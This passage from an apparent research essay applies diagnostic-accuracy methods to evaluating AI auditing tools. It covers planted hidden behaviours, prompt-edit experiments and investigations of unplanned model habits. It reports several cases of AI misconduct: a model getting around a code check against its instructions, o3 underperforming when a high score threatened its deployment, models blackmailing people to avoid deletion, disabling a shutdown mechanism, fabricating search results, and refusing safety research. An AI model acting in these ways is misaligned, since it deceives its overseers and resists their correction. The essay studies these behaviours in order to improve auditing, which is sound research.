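A third set of models had biases in medical reasoning, and the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. A related tool revealed more about a bias involving race in models that had kept their medical accuracy, but less about a bias involving gender in models that had kept their ability to converse. These correlations do not prove that the damage itself changed what the tools could find, but they suggest that an evaluator cannot correct for the damage by assuming that planted behaviours are always easier to find.

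### Attempts at more natural planting

The simplest proposal is to mix unrelated material into the training data. Minder and colleagues found that adding even one unrelated text for every ten on the planted subject greatly weakened the traces, although some models then learned the behaviour less well. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts, and in eight comparisons the activation oracle's success fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. Wang and colleagues recommend against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to, because doing so made the models' reasoning look less natural in all six of their comparisons.

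To imitate how a behaviour might really arise, Szablewski and colleagues repeated the original preference training of OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, with some of the data altered to favour the behaviour. This is expensive and requires data that most developers keep private. It costs much less to plant the behaviour in a model with later preference training and then train a student on that model's outputs, and those students were at least as hard to read as the retrained OLMo 2. When the behaviour was planted in other ways, the students were often easier to read.

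Wang and colleagues instead average the planted model's weights with the original's. In one model, trained to recommend more aggressive treatment for young patients, a mixture of 80% planted and 20% original weights showed the bias as often as before. Increasing the original's share restored more of the model's medical accuracy, but with 60% or less of the planted weights, the bias was too weak to count as planted. They also favour preference training over training the model to imitate example answers, because it did less damage.

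These methods make planted models harder to read or closer to the original, but neither property guarantees realism. Nobody knows what a natural behaviour typically looks like inside a model, so there is nothing to compare the planted ones with. A natural behaviour might leave a strong trace if it came from a large block of similar training data, such as the badly translated examples that made a model answer in Russian. Wang and colleagues warn that developers could optimize for their measures of realism without making the models more realistic.

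### What planted cases can do for natural ones

Planted cases are useful for measuring grading error because the right answer is known. An evaluator can compare an LLM grader with careful human graders, and can measure how often it accepts a wrong answer by pairing each report with a behaviour planted in a different model. The most informative reports are near misses, such as "flatters scientists" for the model that favours Anthropic researchers, because a grader that rejects obvious mismatches may still accept these. The grader's error rates may differ on natural behaviours, where reports are likely to be longer and less definite, so humans still need to check those reports.

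Planted cases can also show that a method does not work. Honesty steering reduced the agent's success from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because steered models produced false confessions, which is a good reason not to give this tool to a similar agent. A poor score is weaker evidence against a method designed for a different purpose. For example, the scenarios behind the Petri summaries mostly concerned sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours resemble. A poor score may also be due to the agent, since a stronger one than Claude Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same tools.

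A good score on planted cases is a reason to try a method on natural ones, but it does not predict how well the method will do there. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, the same kinds of tools failed to help on natural behaviours. A method may also do better on natural cases than on planted ones, because AuditBench models were trained to deny what they do, while many natural behaviours are in plain view. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models whose behaviours were planted in different ways. If a tool's success varies as widely as in AuditBench, its average score is a poor guide to any new case.

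Error rates measured on planted cases can also make a correction inaccurate. In the earlier example with independent errors, the reference had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. Suppose the evaluator had measured 0.90 and 0.99 on planted behaviours, where the causes were clearer and the false candidates easier to reject. The correction formula would then estimate the auditing method's sensitivity at 0.72 and its specificity at 0.84. The uncorrected estimates were 0.70 and 0.82, and the true values are 0.80 and 0.90, so the correction would remove less than a quarter of the error while appearing to remove all of it.

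## Experiments that intervene on behaviours nobody planned

Investigators don't know in advance what causes a behaviour that nobody planned, but they can change a suspected cause and check whether the behaviour changes too. Similarly, when doctors have no acceptable reference standard for a test, they check whether acting on its results has the expected effect.

### Judging a test by its consequences

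Medical researchers can follow patients over time and check whether those who tested positive fall ill more often than those who tested negative. This works only if the disease eventually becomes apparent, and treating patients who tested positive may prevent the illness that would have confirmed their results. Researchers can also look at who improves on treatment, but many patients recover anyway. Presumably for this reason, the melioidosis researchers classed the 63 patients who improved on antibiotics only as possible cases.

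A randomized trial accounts for patients who would have recovered without treatment. Suppose that a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 90% in people who have a disease and does nothing for anyone else. Researchers give it to a random half of the patients who test positive. If 80% of those patients have the disease, the recovery rate will be 32 percentage points higher in the treated half (0.80 × 40). If only 50% have it, the difference will be 20 points. The benefit is therefore larger when more of the positive results are correct, and researchers can measure it without deciding which patients were really ill. But the benefit also depends on the drug, so a small benefit could mean a poor test or a weak treatment. The trial shows whether using the test helps patients, but it doesn't give the test's sensitivity or specificity.

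An investigator can run the same AI model on the same prompt with and without a suspected cause of a behaviour, as many times as necessary, which no doctor can do with a patient. Each experiment gives a result for one suspected cause, and an evaluator can use these results as a reference standard to calculate an auditing method's sensitivity and specificity.

### How CHIVE tests a suspected cause

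Karvonen and colleagues built the largest collection of such verdicts described here, using a procedure they call CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. An AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags an unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer.
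3. The agent tests possible causes with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and a separate AI model applies the same yes-or-no question to every answer.
4. An AI judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. For evaluation data, the researchers keep investigations with an average score of at least 8 out of 10.

Fixing the question in the second step prevents the agent from redefining the behaviour after seeing the results. The researchers also treat only the measured effect of each edit as the truth, not the agent's overall explanation, because many explanations are probably partly wrong or incomplete.

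In the Gemma example, the function takes a random number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. After the renaming, errors fell from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30. That is a drop of 83 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

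Gemma also made the error with the names "upper" and "lower", so the error did not depend on the particular words "max" and "min". It did much better with "multiplier" and "offset", but those names hint at the right arithmetic. The names "a" and "b" give no such hint, which makes it more likely that the original names were misleading Gemma.

### What the labels leave out

A claim is labelled true if the edit changes the behaviour's measured rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change is at most 15. True labels are more reliable than false ones. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it, the measured rate will still change by more than 15 points by chance in about a quarter of experiments, but almost never by 50. If an edit really lowers the rate from 60% to 40%, the claim has about a one-in-three chance of being labelled false.

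Discarding everything between 15 and 50 points prevents many labelling mistakes, but it also removes most causes of moderate strength. Some behaviours can hardly produce a true claim. If a behaviour occurs in 30% of answers, for example, an edit that eliminates it lowers the rate by only 30 points, which is below the 50-point cut-off.

Karvonen and colleagues then applied three filters. An AI judge removed claims with a vague mechanism, such as a story's elements somehow leading to a particular character's name. An agent repeated each edit from a description of its intent, and the researchers dropped claims that did not reproduce. They also dropped edits that changed more than one thing. For Gemma, 1,294 of the 4,433 claims remained, 682 true and 612 false. Some claims were removed to balance the two labels, so the final proportions don't measure how often a plausible explanation is right.

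The filters make the reference more trustworthy but the cases less typical. As in a medical study of severe cases, an auditing method will probably score better on strong, clearly defined causes than on the full range found in practice. More capable models produced fewer behaviours with a concrete cause, so this limitation may grow.

The false claims can be believable. For example, Gemma recommended MiniLM, a program that cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. A reasonable guess was that Gemma had failed to account for what a chatbot does. Adding a requirement to answer users in natural language made no difference, so the guess could be used as a false claim because the experiment gave evidence against it.

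### Three tools that did not help

The researchers used these claims to test tools that read a model's internal activity. Claude Opus 4.8 saw the transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 points. In some versions, it could also query one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle answers questions about the model's internal activity.
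- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes the activity at chosen points in the text.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks the activity into features with short labels.

The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect prediction would score 1. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors:

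| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript. Allowing more queries or switching to a second model under study did not help. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

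With the NLA, Opus predicted more often that an edit would do nothing. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so Youden's J fell from 0.47 to 0.44. The NLA would have looked harmful if tested only on true claims, and useful if tested only on false ones.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not the link between them. An AI judge found an NLA output that stated the link for only three of 479 true claims. Outputs that omit the link can mislead. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions kept mentioning famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Similar tools have helped with planted behaviours, where the planted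 subject often stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone who can run the edit does not need to predict its result. They intend the test as a stand-in for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested drove a behaviour, and the tools may perform differently on those questions. They did not let the predictor intervene on the model, because that would come close to running the experiment itself. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some results may be unpredictable from the transcript and the model's activity. The finding covers only tools that read the model's activity, and other kinds might do better.

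A smaller experiment tested the auditor's other task, thinking of the right candidate explanation. The researchers took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested a cause, including the Russian answer to an English prompt, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are few, but they suggest that choosing between explanations is often harder than thinking of them. This makes it more reasonable to score auditing methods on how well they choose between stated candidates.

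Asking a model to predict its own behaviour may add little to an outside prediction. After training on CHIVE's results, models became much better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, roughly matching Opus. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well.

### Retraining without the suspected data

Prompt edits cannot show how a model came to be sensitive to particular words. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Chunky Post-Training* using Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 whose developers have published all the data they used to turn it into an assistant. If a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 may reply that he did not invent it.

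To find where such a habit came from, the researchers had an AI model describe every training prompt and response in ten short phrases each. When an answer was faulty, one AI judge listed its features without being told what was wrong with it, and a second picked the features most responsible for the fault. The researchers then retrieved the 1,000 closest descriptions of training responses and counted how often each feature of the prompt behind the faulty answer appeared in the matching training prompts. The feature with the highest count was the suspected trigger.

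In one case, Tülu 3 wrote unwanted code when a request used very formal language, and 831 of the 1,000 matches also used that kind of language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

This search finds correlations, so it can only suggest a cause. In the lightning rod case, it pointed to about 250 examples that correct false premises, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. These came from a dataset of about 11,000 prompts used to train the model to push back against users. Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples and of examples that answer questions about true inventions. Removing false-premise examples or adding true-invention examples made the models less likely to reject true facts. The models still rejected more than 90% of the false ones,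 so they had not stopped contradicting people altogether.

Excluding the rest of the pushback dataset lowered the rate of wrong rejections further, so the 250 examples were not the only source. An experiment that removed only those examples would have underestimated how much of the behaviour came from the training data. Removing the whole dataset first could not have shown whether the invention questions mattered more than the general lesson in contradicting users.

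An experiment on a harmless habit gave a clearer result. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part mathematics questions with a phrase expressing hope that the solution is correct. More than 100,000 training examples pair such questions with this phrase. When the researchers deleted the phrase from the data, the retrained model never used it.

### What later training stages could change

Tülu 3's developers trained it on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Murray and colleagues observed the faults in the finished model. However, their retraining experiments do not include the full reinforcement learning pipeline, so the results don't show how much the finished model would improve if its developers removed the suspected examples and repeated all the training that followed.

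Published versions of Tülu 3 from each training stage give some evidence of what later training does to learned habits. The habits usually survived, but some grew stronger and others weaker, and the researchers could not predict which. A later stage might also reward a behaviour and restore it after the original examples were gone. The study does not cover behaviours that first appear during reinforcement learning. Removing examples may not be possible for those, because the scoring system could be the cause.

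Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* extends the method to preference training. After that stage, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, provided that the request came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The researchers used the model's internal activity to rank 378,000 preference examples by how closely each resembled this change. They then altered the data and repeated the preference training:

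| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked examples | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in the highest-ranked examples | 78% |
| Remove answers from the four worst of the 20 AI models that supplied them | 84% |

Goodfire also retrained after removing examples at random, which is a necessary control because training on less data could itself change a model. Some harmful answers remained after each change, which may mean that the ranking missed some of the examples that caused them.

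This case also has two correct explanations. The formatting instruction is a cause in the prompt, because the model refuses when it is removed. The preference examples are a cause in the training. An auditor who named either would be right, but an evaluator with only one of the two experiments could wrongly mark the other answer as false.

### Testing a motive by its predictions

Investigators can't delete a motive from a prompt or a dataset, so they have to test it through its consequences. *Model Incrimination* describes a protocol for this and applies it in six simulated tasks. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning for possible explanations, then change the prompt or the simulated environment and see which explanation predicts the result. Because they have no known truth to check against, they rely on agreement among independent experiments.

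*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a blog post on the same research, calls this work model forensics and describes a case involving Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model had to add an automatic check to a software library and commit the change. The check blocked the commit because the library already contained many of the errors it detects. In 13% of attempts, Kimi violated its instructions by getting around the check instead of fixing all the errors. Its written reasoning often mentioned how much work the fixes would be.

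If Kimi was avoiding work, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The investigators reduced the number of errors, and the rate of shortcuts fell smoothly. If Kimi had instead misunderstood the instructions, it should sometimes have advised against fixing the errors when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did. Together, the two results support the explanation that Kimi was avoiding work better than either does alone.

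The investigators also tested whether Kimi believed it was acting against the user's wishes. If so, it might try to hide the shortcut. They let it choose between a broad review of its work, which would reveal the shortcut, and a narrow one, which would not. It did not choose the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after doing the work properly.

That result is weak evidence of innocence. Kimi may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been unwilling to go as far as a cover-up. Suppose an investigator initially puts the chance of deliberate wrongdoing at 30%, and the review test would expose a fifth of real cases and never give a false alarm. A negative result would lower the chance only to about 26%. To learn how sensitive the test is, investigators could try it on a model already known to conceal its shortcuts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* likewise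 recommends giving failed predictions little weight unless there is good reason, such as a positive control, to think the experiment would have worked.

### How interventions go wrong as a reference

These experiments test different senses of "cause", and each can wrongly accept or reject a candidate:

| Experiment | What it tests | How it can accept a false cause | How it can miss a real one |
|---|---|---|---|
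| Edit the prompt | Which features of the prompt matter | The edit also changes something else | Another feature produces the same behaviour |
| Remove data and retrain | Which examples taught the behaviour | Training runs differ by chance | Other data or a later stage teaches it too |
| Test predictions in a changed environment | Which motive best explains the behaviour | Another motive predicts the same result | The test is too weak, or the model recognises it |

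Confounded edits are the main danger in prompt experiments. Deleting a paragraph from a long prompt also shortens the prompt and may remove an instruction the investigator had not noticed. The best protection is to change the same feature in several ways, as with Gemma's parameter names. An edit can also be incomplete. An investigator might delete a company's name from the instructions but leave it in an attached file, and wrongly conclude that the name has no effect.

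Backup causes are harder to deal with, because even a clean edit can fail to reveal a real cause. A patient with two infections may still have a fever after an antibiotic has cured one of them. Aditya and Gerson describe such a case in *Why did my model do that?*. Kimi K2.5 was asked to improve an email to investors, and company files revealed that the main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model raised the alarm in 65% of attempts. Removing the ethically troubling content reduced this to 35%. Removing either the legal concerns or the risk to investors alone lowered the original rate by only about 10 points, but removing several factors together brought it down to about 3%. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect on its own, but had a noticeable effect once several other factors were gone.

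CHIVE's cut-offs would handle this case badly. The ethical content was the strongest single cause, but it moved the rate by 30 points and so would fall into the discarded middle band. The legal and investor concerns would count as false. The combined edit moved the rate by more than 60 points, but CHIVE would filter it out because it changes several things.

An investigator can look for backup causes by testing combinations of suspected features in a prompt. Five features have 32 combinations, and collecting 30 answers for each makes 960, which is affordable. CHIVE investigations cost about $2 each, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Most evaluators would be unable to retrain a model 32 times.

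Retraining also introduces error because two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models. Sampling thousands of answers from each model does not remove this error, because the comparison still has only one model on each side. Suppose a behaviour's rate varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Even if the suspected data had no effect, a run without it would show a rate at least 20 points lower than a run with it about 8% of the time. With four runs on each side, this would happen about 0.2% of the time. Murray and colleagues varied the amounts of both kinds of data, which protects against this error better than a single comparison does.

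Even an intervention that rarely confirms a false cause may miss many real ones because of backup causes. Suppose the reference in the earlier example of 1,000 candidates still has a sensitivity of 0.70 but a specificity of 0.99. If the errors are independent, the auditing method's apparent sensitivity is 0.78, close to the true 0.80, but its apparent specificity is 0.82 instead of 0.90. If the method and the experiments both tend to miss weak causes, the apparent sensitivity will be too high.

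An evaluator can look for missed causes by retesting a random sample of the rejected candidates with the known causes removed. The share that now changes the behaviour gives a minimum estimate of how many rejected candidates are real causes, and a correction formula can use that estimate.

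## Verdicts reached by investigators and expert panels

An experiment can show that one edit changes a behaviour, but somebody still has to draw an overall conclusion from the experiments, transcripts and training records. Doctors have the same difficulty with conditions such as dementia and heart failure, which often have no single decisive test. Researchers who need a reference standard for these conditions often ask a panel of experts to study everything known about each patient and agree on a diagnosis.

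### How an expert panel works

*A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections* evaluates a test that uses a patient's own proteins to tell the two kinds of infection apart. Three physicians reviewed the data from each patient's whole illness and chose one of four labels: bacterial, viral, no infection or indeterminate. They saw neither the new test's result nor one another's labels, so a forceful colleague could not sway the others. A label became the diagnosis if at least two physicians chose it.

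A composite reference standard applies the same rule to every patient, whereas a panel can discount a positive test result that doesn't fit the rest of the patient's record. But another panel might decide differently. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies that had used panels and found that how researchers ran them varied greatly.

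Among the studies that reported panel size, 46% used panels of two and 29% used panels of three, which Bertens and colleagues consider low for cases difficult enough to need a panel. If three experts are each right 80% of the time about whether a disease is present, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The gain is smaller when the experts tend to make the same errors. In nearly all the studies the experts worked from written summaries, and only nine studies also gave them original material such as X-ray images. About a quarter of the studies let the panel see what happened to the patient later.

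Researchers also have to decide whether the panel should see the index test's result. Of the 53 studies that reported on blinding, 32 withheld at least one test result, and 23 of those withheld the index test. The other 21 showed the panel everything, which risks incorporation bias because the experts may give the index test too much weight. But withholding a good test can cause wrong diagnoses. Two studies used *staged unblinding*, in which the panel decides once without the index test's result and again with it, so readers can see how many diagnoses the result changed.

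When members disagree, panels may discuss the case, vote, ask another expert or look for more information. Discussion can correct a mistake but can also let one member dominate. Bertens and colleagues call for research on whether joint decisions are better than combining members' separate judgments. Researchers can measure how much a verdict depends on who sits on the panel. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for a disorder of the passage between the nose and the middle ear, six experts formed two panels. Each panel judged about half of the patients, but 20 patients went to both.

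To save time, some studies send the panel only the unclear cases. *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, a study of fainting, accepted a diagnosis without further review if the first doctor, a research doctor and a year of follow-up all supported it. Three outside specialists reviewed the rest. As in discrepant analysis, a wrong diagnosis would count as correct if both doctors made the same error and follow-up did not expose it.

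Readers often can't tell which of these choices researchers made. According to Bertens and colleagues, 83% of the studies left out information that another team would need to repeat the procedure. A quarter did not fully describe who was on the panel, and 69% did not fully describe how it reached decisions. Only 36% explained what happened when members disagreed, and 17 of the 81 studies gave a figure for how reproducible the diagnoses were. Reporting had not improved over time. Researchers have since written a reporting standard for expert panels, *The LEADING guideline*.

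For an audit, the panel could be investigators who had no part in developing the auditing method. They would see the transcripts and experimental results, record their verdicts separately, and only then read the method's report. If many verdicts then changed, the report might have given a good explanation that the panel had missed, or it might just have been persuasive. To tell which, an evaluator could include some reports with explanations known to be false and count how often the panel adopted them.

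### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the verdict of the company's own investigators on a natural behaviour. Several generations of its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025. The investigators concluded that the habit came from training for an optional "Nerdy" personality and then spread to the models' other answers.

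The first evidence was that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions. By those figures, the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality. This is a strong association, but it does not show that training caused the mentions. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk about fantasy games more often than other users.

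The investigators next examined the rewards, using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to help compare answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the answers were to the same tasks, differences between tasks can't explain this result. But the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the higher scores may have been for that playfulness. The investigators could easily test this by replacing only the creature word in each answer and scoring the answer again.

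Goblins also appeared in answers without the Nerdy personality, which still needs explaining. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The investigators took this as evidence that the habit had transferred from one setting to the other. They also found many creature words in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, which suggests how the habit could have spread. When developers reuse a model's answers as training examples, the next round of training strengthens any rewarded habit those answers contain. However, something else could have raised both rates, such as another reward or another source of training examples.

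OpenAI's later changes only partly test its explanation. Mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after the company retired the personality in mid-March, which supports the claim that the personality was producing many of them but does not show why the model had learned the habit. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, so the personality's instructions were not necessary for the habit. That fits OpenAI's explanation, because GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators identified the cause, but it would also fit a different source in the training data.

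The missing experiment is to retrain the same model without the Nerdy reward and change nothing else. If goblins became rarer even in ordinary answers, across several pairs of training runs, that would show the reward was a cause of the wider habit. OpenAI did remove the reward, but it also filtered creature words out of the training data. Filtering would probably reduce the goblins whatever had caused them, so a later model with fewer goblins would not confirm the explanation. Training the model with both the reward and the filter, with each alone, and with neither would separate the two effects.

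Without that experiment, the explanation is probable but not established. An evaluator could reasonably include "the Nerdy reward contributed" as a real cause in a reference standard, with some allowance for error, but including "the Nerdy reward was the only source" would be much riskier. The investigation also led to new auditing tools at OpenAI, and the goblin case would be a poor test of any tool that helped produce the verdict.

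### When the experts disagree about o3

Claims about motives are harder to settle, as a 2026 dispute about OpenAI's o3 model shows. In one test, models sometimes performed worse at mathematics than they could after reading that a high score would count against their deployment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* classes a bad action in such cases as a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm, and as misalignment if it knowingly violated the user's intent.

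Aditya and Gerson favoured the explanation that o3 had underperformed by mistake. They had mainly studied another model, DeepSeek R1, whose written reasoning showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to do badly. They made two separate sets of changes to the test to clarify the user's intentions, without telling the model to do its best. R1 almost stopped underperforming, and the changes also worked on o3. They concluded that confusion explained nearly all of the underperformance in both models, but they were less sure about o3 because they could not read its full reasoning.

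A researcher from an earlier, larger study of o3 objected that confusion could not explain everything. That study had varied the stated consequence of a high score. The model underperformed when the consequence concerned its deployment or the loss of its abilities, but not when it was unrelated, such as a change to a spreadsheet. If the model had merely mistaken the document for an instruction, it should have underperformed in both cases.

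Aditya and Gerson replied that the user's request had also mentioned deployment, so a warning about deployment conflicted with the request but a warning about a spreadsheet did not. They said this conflict could have caused confusion only in the deployment cases. The other side then reported results from versions of the request that did not mention deployment. In several of these, o3's accuracy was still 4 to 14 percentage points lower when a high score threatened its deployment or abilities. The unrelated consequences again had no significant effect.

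Aditya and Gerson accepted that these results answered their objection, and said their original conclusion about o3 had been too strong. The objector accepted that confusion could explain the behaviour in their version of the test. The earlier study had claimed only that a wish to avoid the consequences at least partly explained the behaviour.

They did not settle how large that part was, or how much the clarifying changes proved. The objector argued that investigators can almost always find some change that makes a bad behaviour disappear, even in a model trained to underperform on purpose. Aditya and Gerson answered that they had not searched for such a change, because they had designed both sets for R1 and applied them to o3 without adjustment. This answers the charge that they tried many changes and reported only the ones that worked, but it does not show that the changes would have left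 a deliberately underperforming model unaffected.

Suppose that clarifying the user's intentions stops the behaviour in 95% of cases where the model is confused, but also in 60% of cases where it is deliberately avoiding the consequences. An investigator who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should put the chance of confusion at only 61% after seeing the behaviour stop. Researchers could estimate the true value of the assumed 60% by trying the same clarification on models they had trained to underperform deliberately.

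Much of the disagreement also came from the wording of the claims. A panel could assess "confusion fully explains o3's behaviour" and "avoiding the consequences plays some part" separately, and the evidence favours the second. A panel asked only whether o3 was confused would probably split. The infection study's "indeterminate" label is useful for such cases, but an evaluator who drops all of them will score auditing methods on the easier cases.

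### Ten verdicts that changed

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours for which investigators later found less alarming explanations:

| What the model did | Later explanation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results when the real ones contained planted defamatory claims about Anthropic | It took the planted text for an attack, which training had taught it to ignore |
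| Claude 4.5 models refused to help with some safety research | Similar cases in a later model suggest they may have suspected an attempt to get around their safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview used overly aggressive methods to finish tasks | It was too eager to achieve the user's goals |
| Models blackmailed people when faced with deletion | An instruction to consider their own goals encouraged it |
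| Gemini 3.1 Pro took undesirable actions in tests | It often treated the tests as puzzles or as simulations without consequences |
| Models disabled a mechanism for shutting them down | They were unsure which of two instructions had priority |
| Gemini models took the harmful action that a test was looking for | They recognised the test and took the action on purpose |
| Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one tool | The tool was faulty, and the instructions did not cover that case |
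| Kimi K2 Thinking wrote known answers into its solution | It showed poor judgement, and stopped when it had to note whether it was doing this |
| DeepSeek R1 underperformed in mathematics | It took a document about consequences for an instruction to do badly |

These cases show that a first verdict can be wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the post selected them to make that point. Some of the explanations are also better supported than others. Clarifying the instructions stopped models from disabling the shutdown mechanism, which is good evidence that they had been confused. Removing the instruction about goals reduced blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%, so something else must account for the remaining blackmail. Not every explanation is reassuring, since a model that takes serious risks because it is too eager to finish a task can still do harm.

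The second verdict can be wrong too. In the research that the R1 case comes from, confusion had seemed to explain o3's behaviour as well. A reference for audits should therefore record when investigators reached each verdict and on what evidence, so that others can revise it. Evaluators should not reopen only the verdicts that conflict with an auditing method's results, because that would repeat discrepant analysis.

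### Only some behaviours get investigated

Investigators usually choose cases that already look suspicious, which distorts accuracy figures in a way that medical researchers have long recognised. *Verification bias* arises when a test's result influences which patients receive the reference standard, and researchers calculate accuracy from those patients alone. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and doctors perform a biopsy on some of them:

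| Scan | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the 115 people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It was normal in 35 of the 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%. But doctors had biopsied three quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones, so the calculation leaves out most of the cancers that the scan missed.

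Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It assumes that the people who had a biopsy are representative of everyone with the same scan result. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of people with positive and negative results, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of verified people in each group who have the disease. Then:

corrected sensitivity = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂)

corrected specificity = n₂(1 − p₂) / [n₁(1 − p₁) + n₂(1 − p₂)]

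In the example, p₁ is 50/75 and p₂ is 5/40. The corrected sensitivity and specificity are 57% and 91%, almost the reverse of the original figures.

The correction works only if, among people with the same test result, the decision to verify does not depend on whether they have the disease. If doctors had chosen the 40 people with normal scans for verification because they had other symptoms of cancer, 5/40 would be too high an estimate for the remaining 360. If those symptoms were recorded, analysts can allow for them by calculating separately for people with and without them. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* states that when other information also affects who gets the reference test, even the share of positive results that are correct can be biased.

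The correction also depends heavily on a few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87% instead of 57%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case among the women who received the reference test would have lowered it to 70%.

Analysts therefore need to verify a random share of the people with negative results, as Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) recommend in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*. In their data from a prostate cancer study with three screening tests, 221 men were negative on all three, and only one of them had a biopsy. A correction based on test results alone has to treat him as representative of the other 220, although he was biopsied because software had flagged something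 on his scan.

Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it, unrecognised, in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

The same thing can happen in audits. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes that companies send only the most suspicious incidents to investigators, because each investigation takes so much work. This makes sense for safety, but the investigated incidents are a poor sample for measuring accuracy. Take the earlier auditing method, which accepts 240 of 300 real causes and 70 of 700 false ones. If investigators check 80% of the candidates it accepts and 5% of those it rejects, its sensitivity among the checked candidates will be about 98% and its specificity 36%. The correction recovers the true 80% and 90% on average, if investigators choose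 which candidates to check at random within each group.

Investigators who concentrate on conspicuous behaviours are unlikely to check a random sample of the rejected candidates. Conspicuous behaviours probably have stronger causes, which the auditing method is less likely to miss. If missed causes were half as common among the rejected candidates that investigators check as among all rejected candidates, the corrected sensitivity would be 89%, which is still too high. To prevent this, evaluators could record how conspicuous each behaviour is before any investigation, check some candidates at each level of conspicuousness, and apply the correction within each level.

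No such calculation can account for behaviours that nobody has noticed. In the cancer example, the 385 people without a biopsy still had a scan, so analysts know how many there were and what the scan showed. Unnoticed behaviours are not counted. OpenAI measured the early rise in goblins only because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked colleagues to include the words in a check of the model's verbal habits. A less amusing habit might have escaped attention for longer. Evaluators can miss fewer behaviours by checking randomly chosen conversations instead of waiting for complaints.

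### Reporting agreement instead of accuracy

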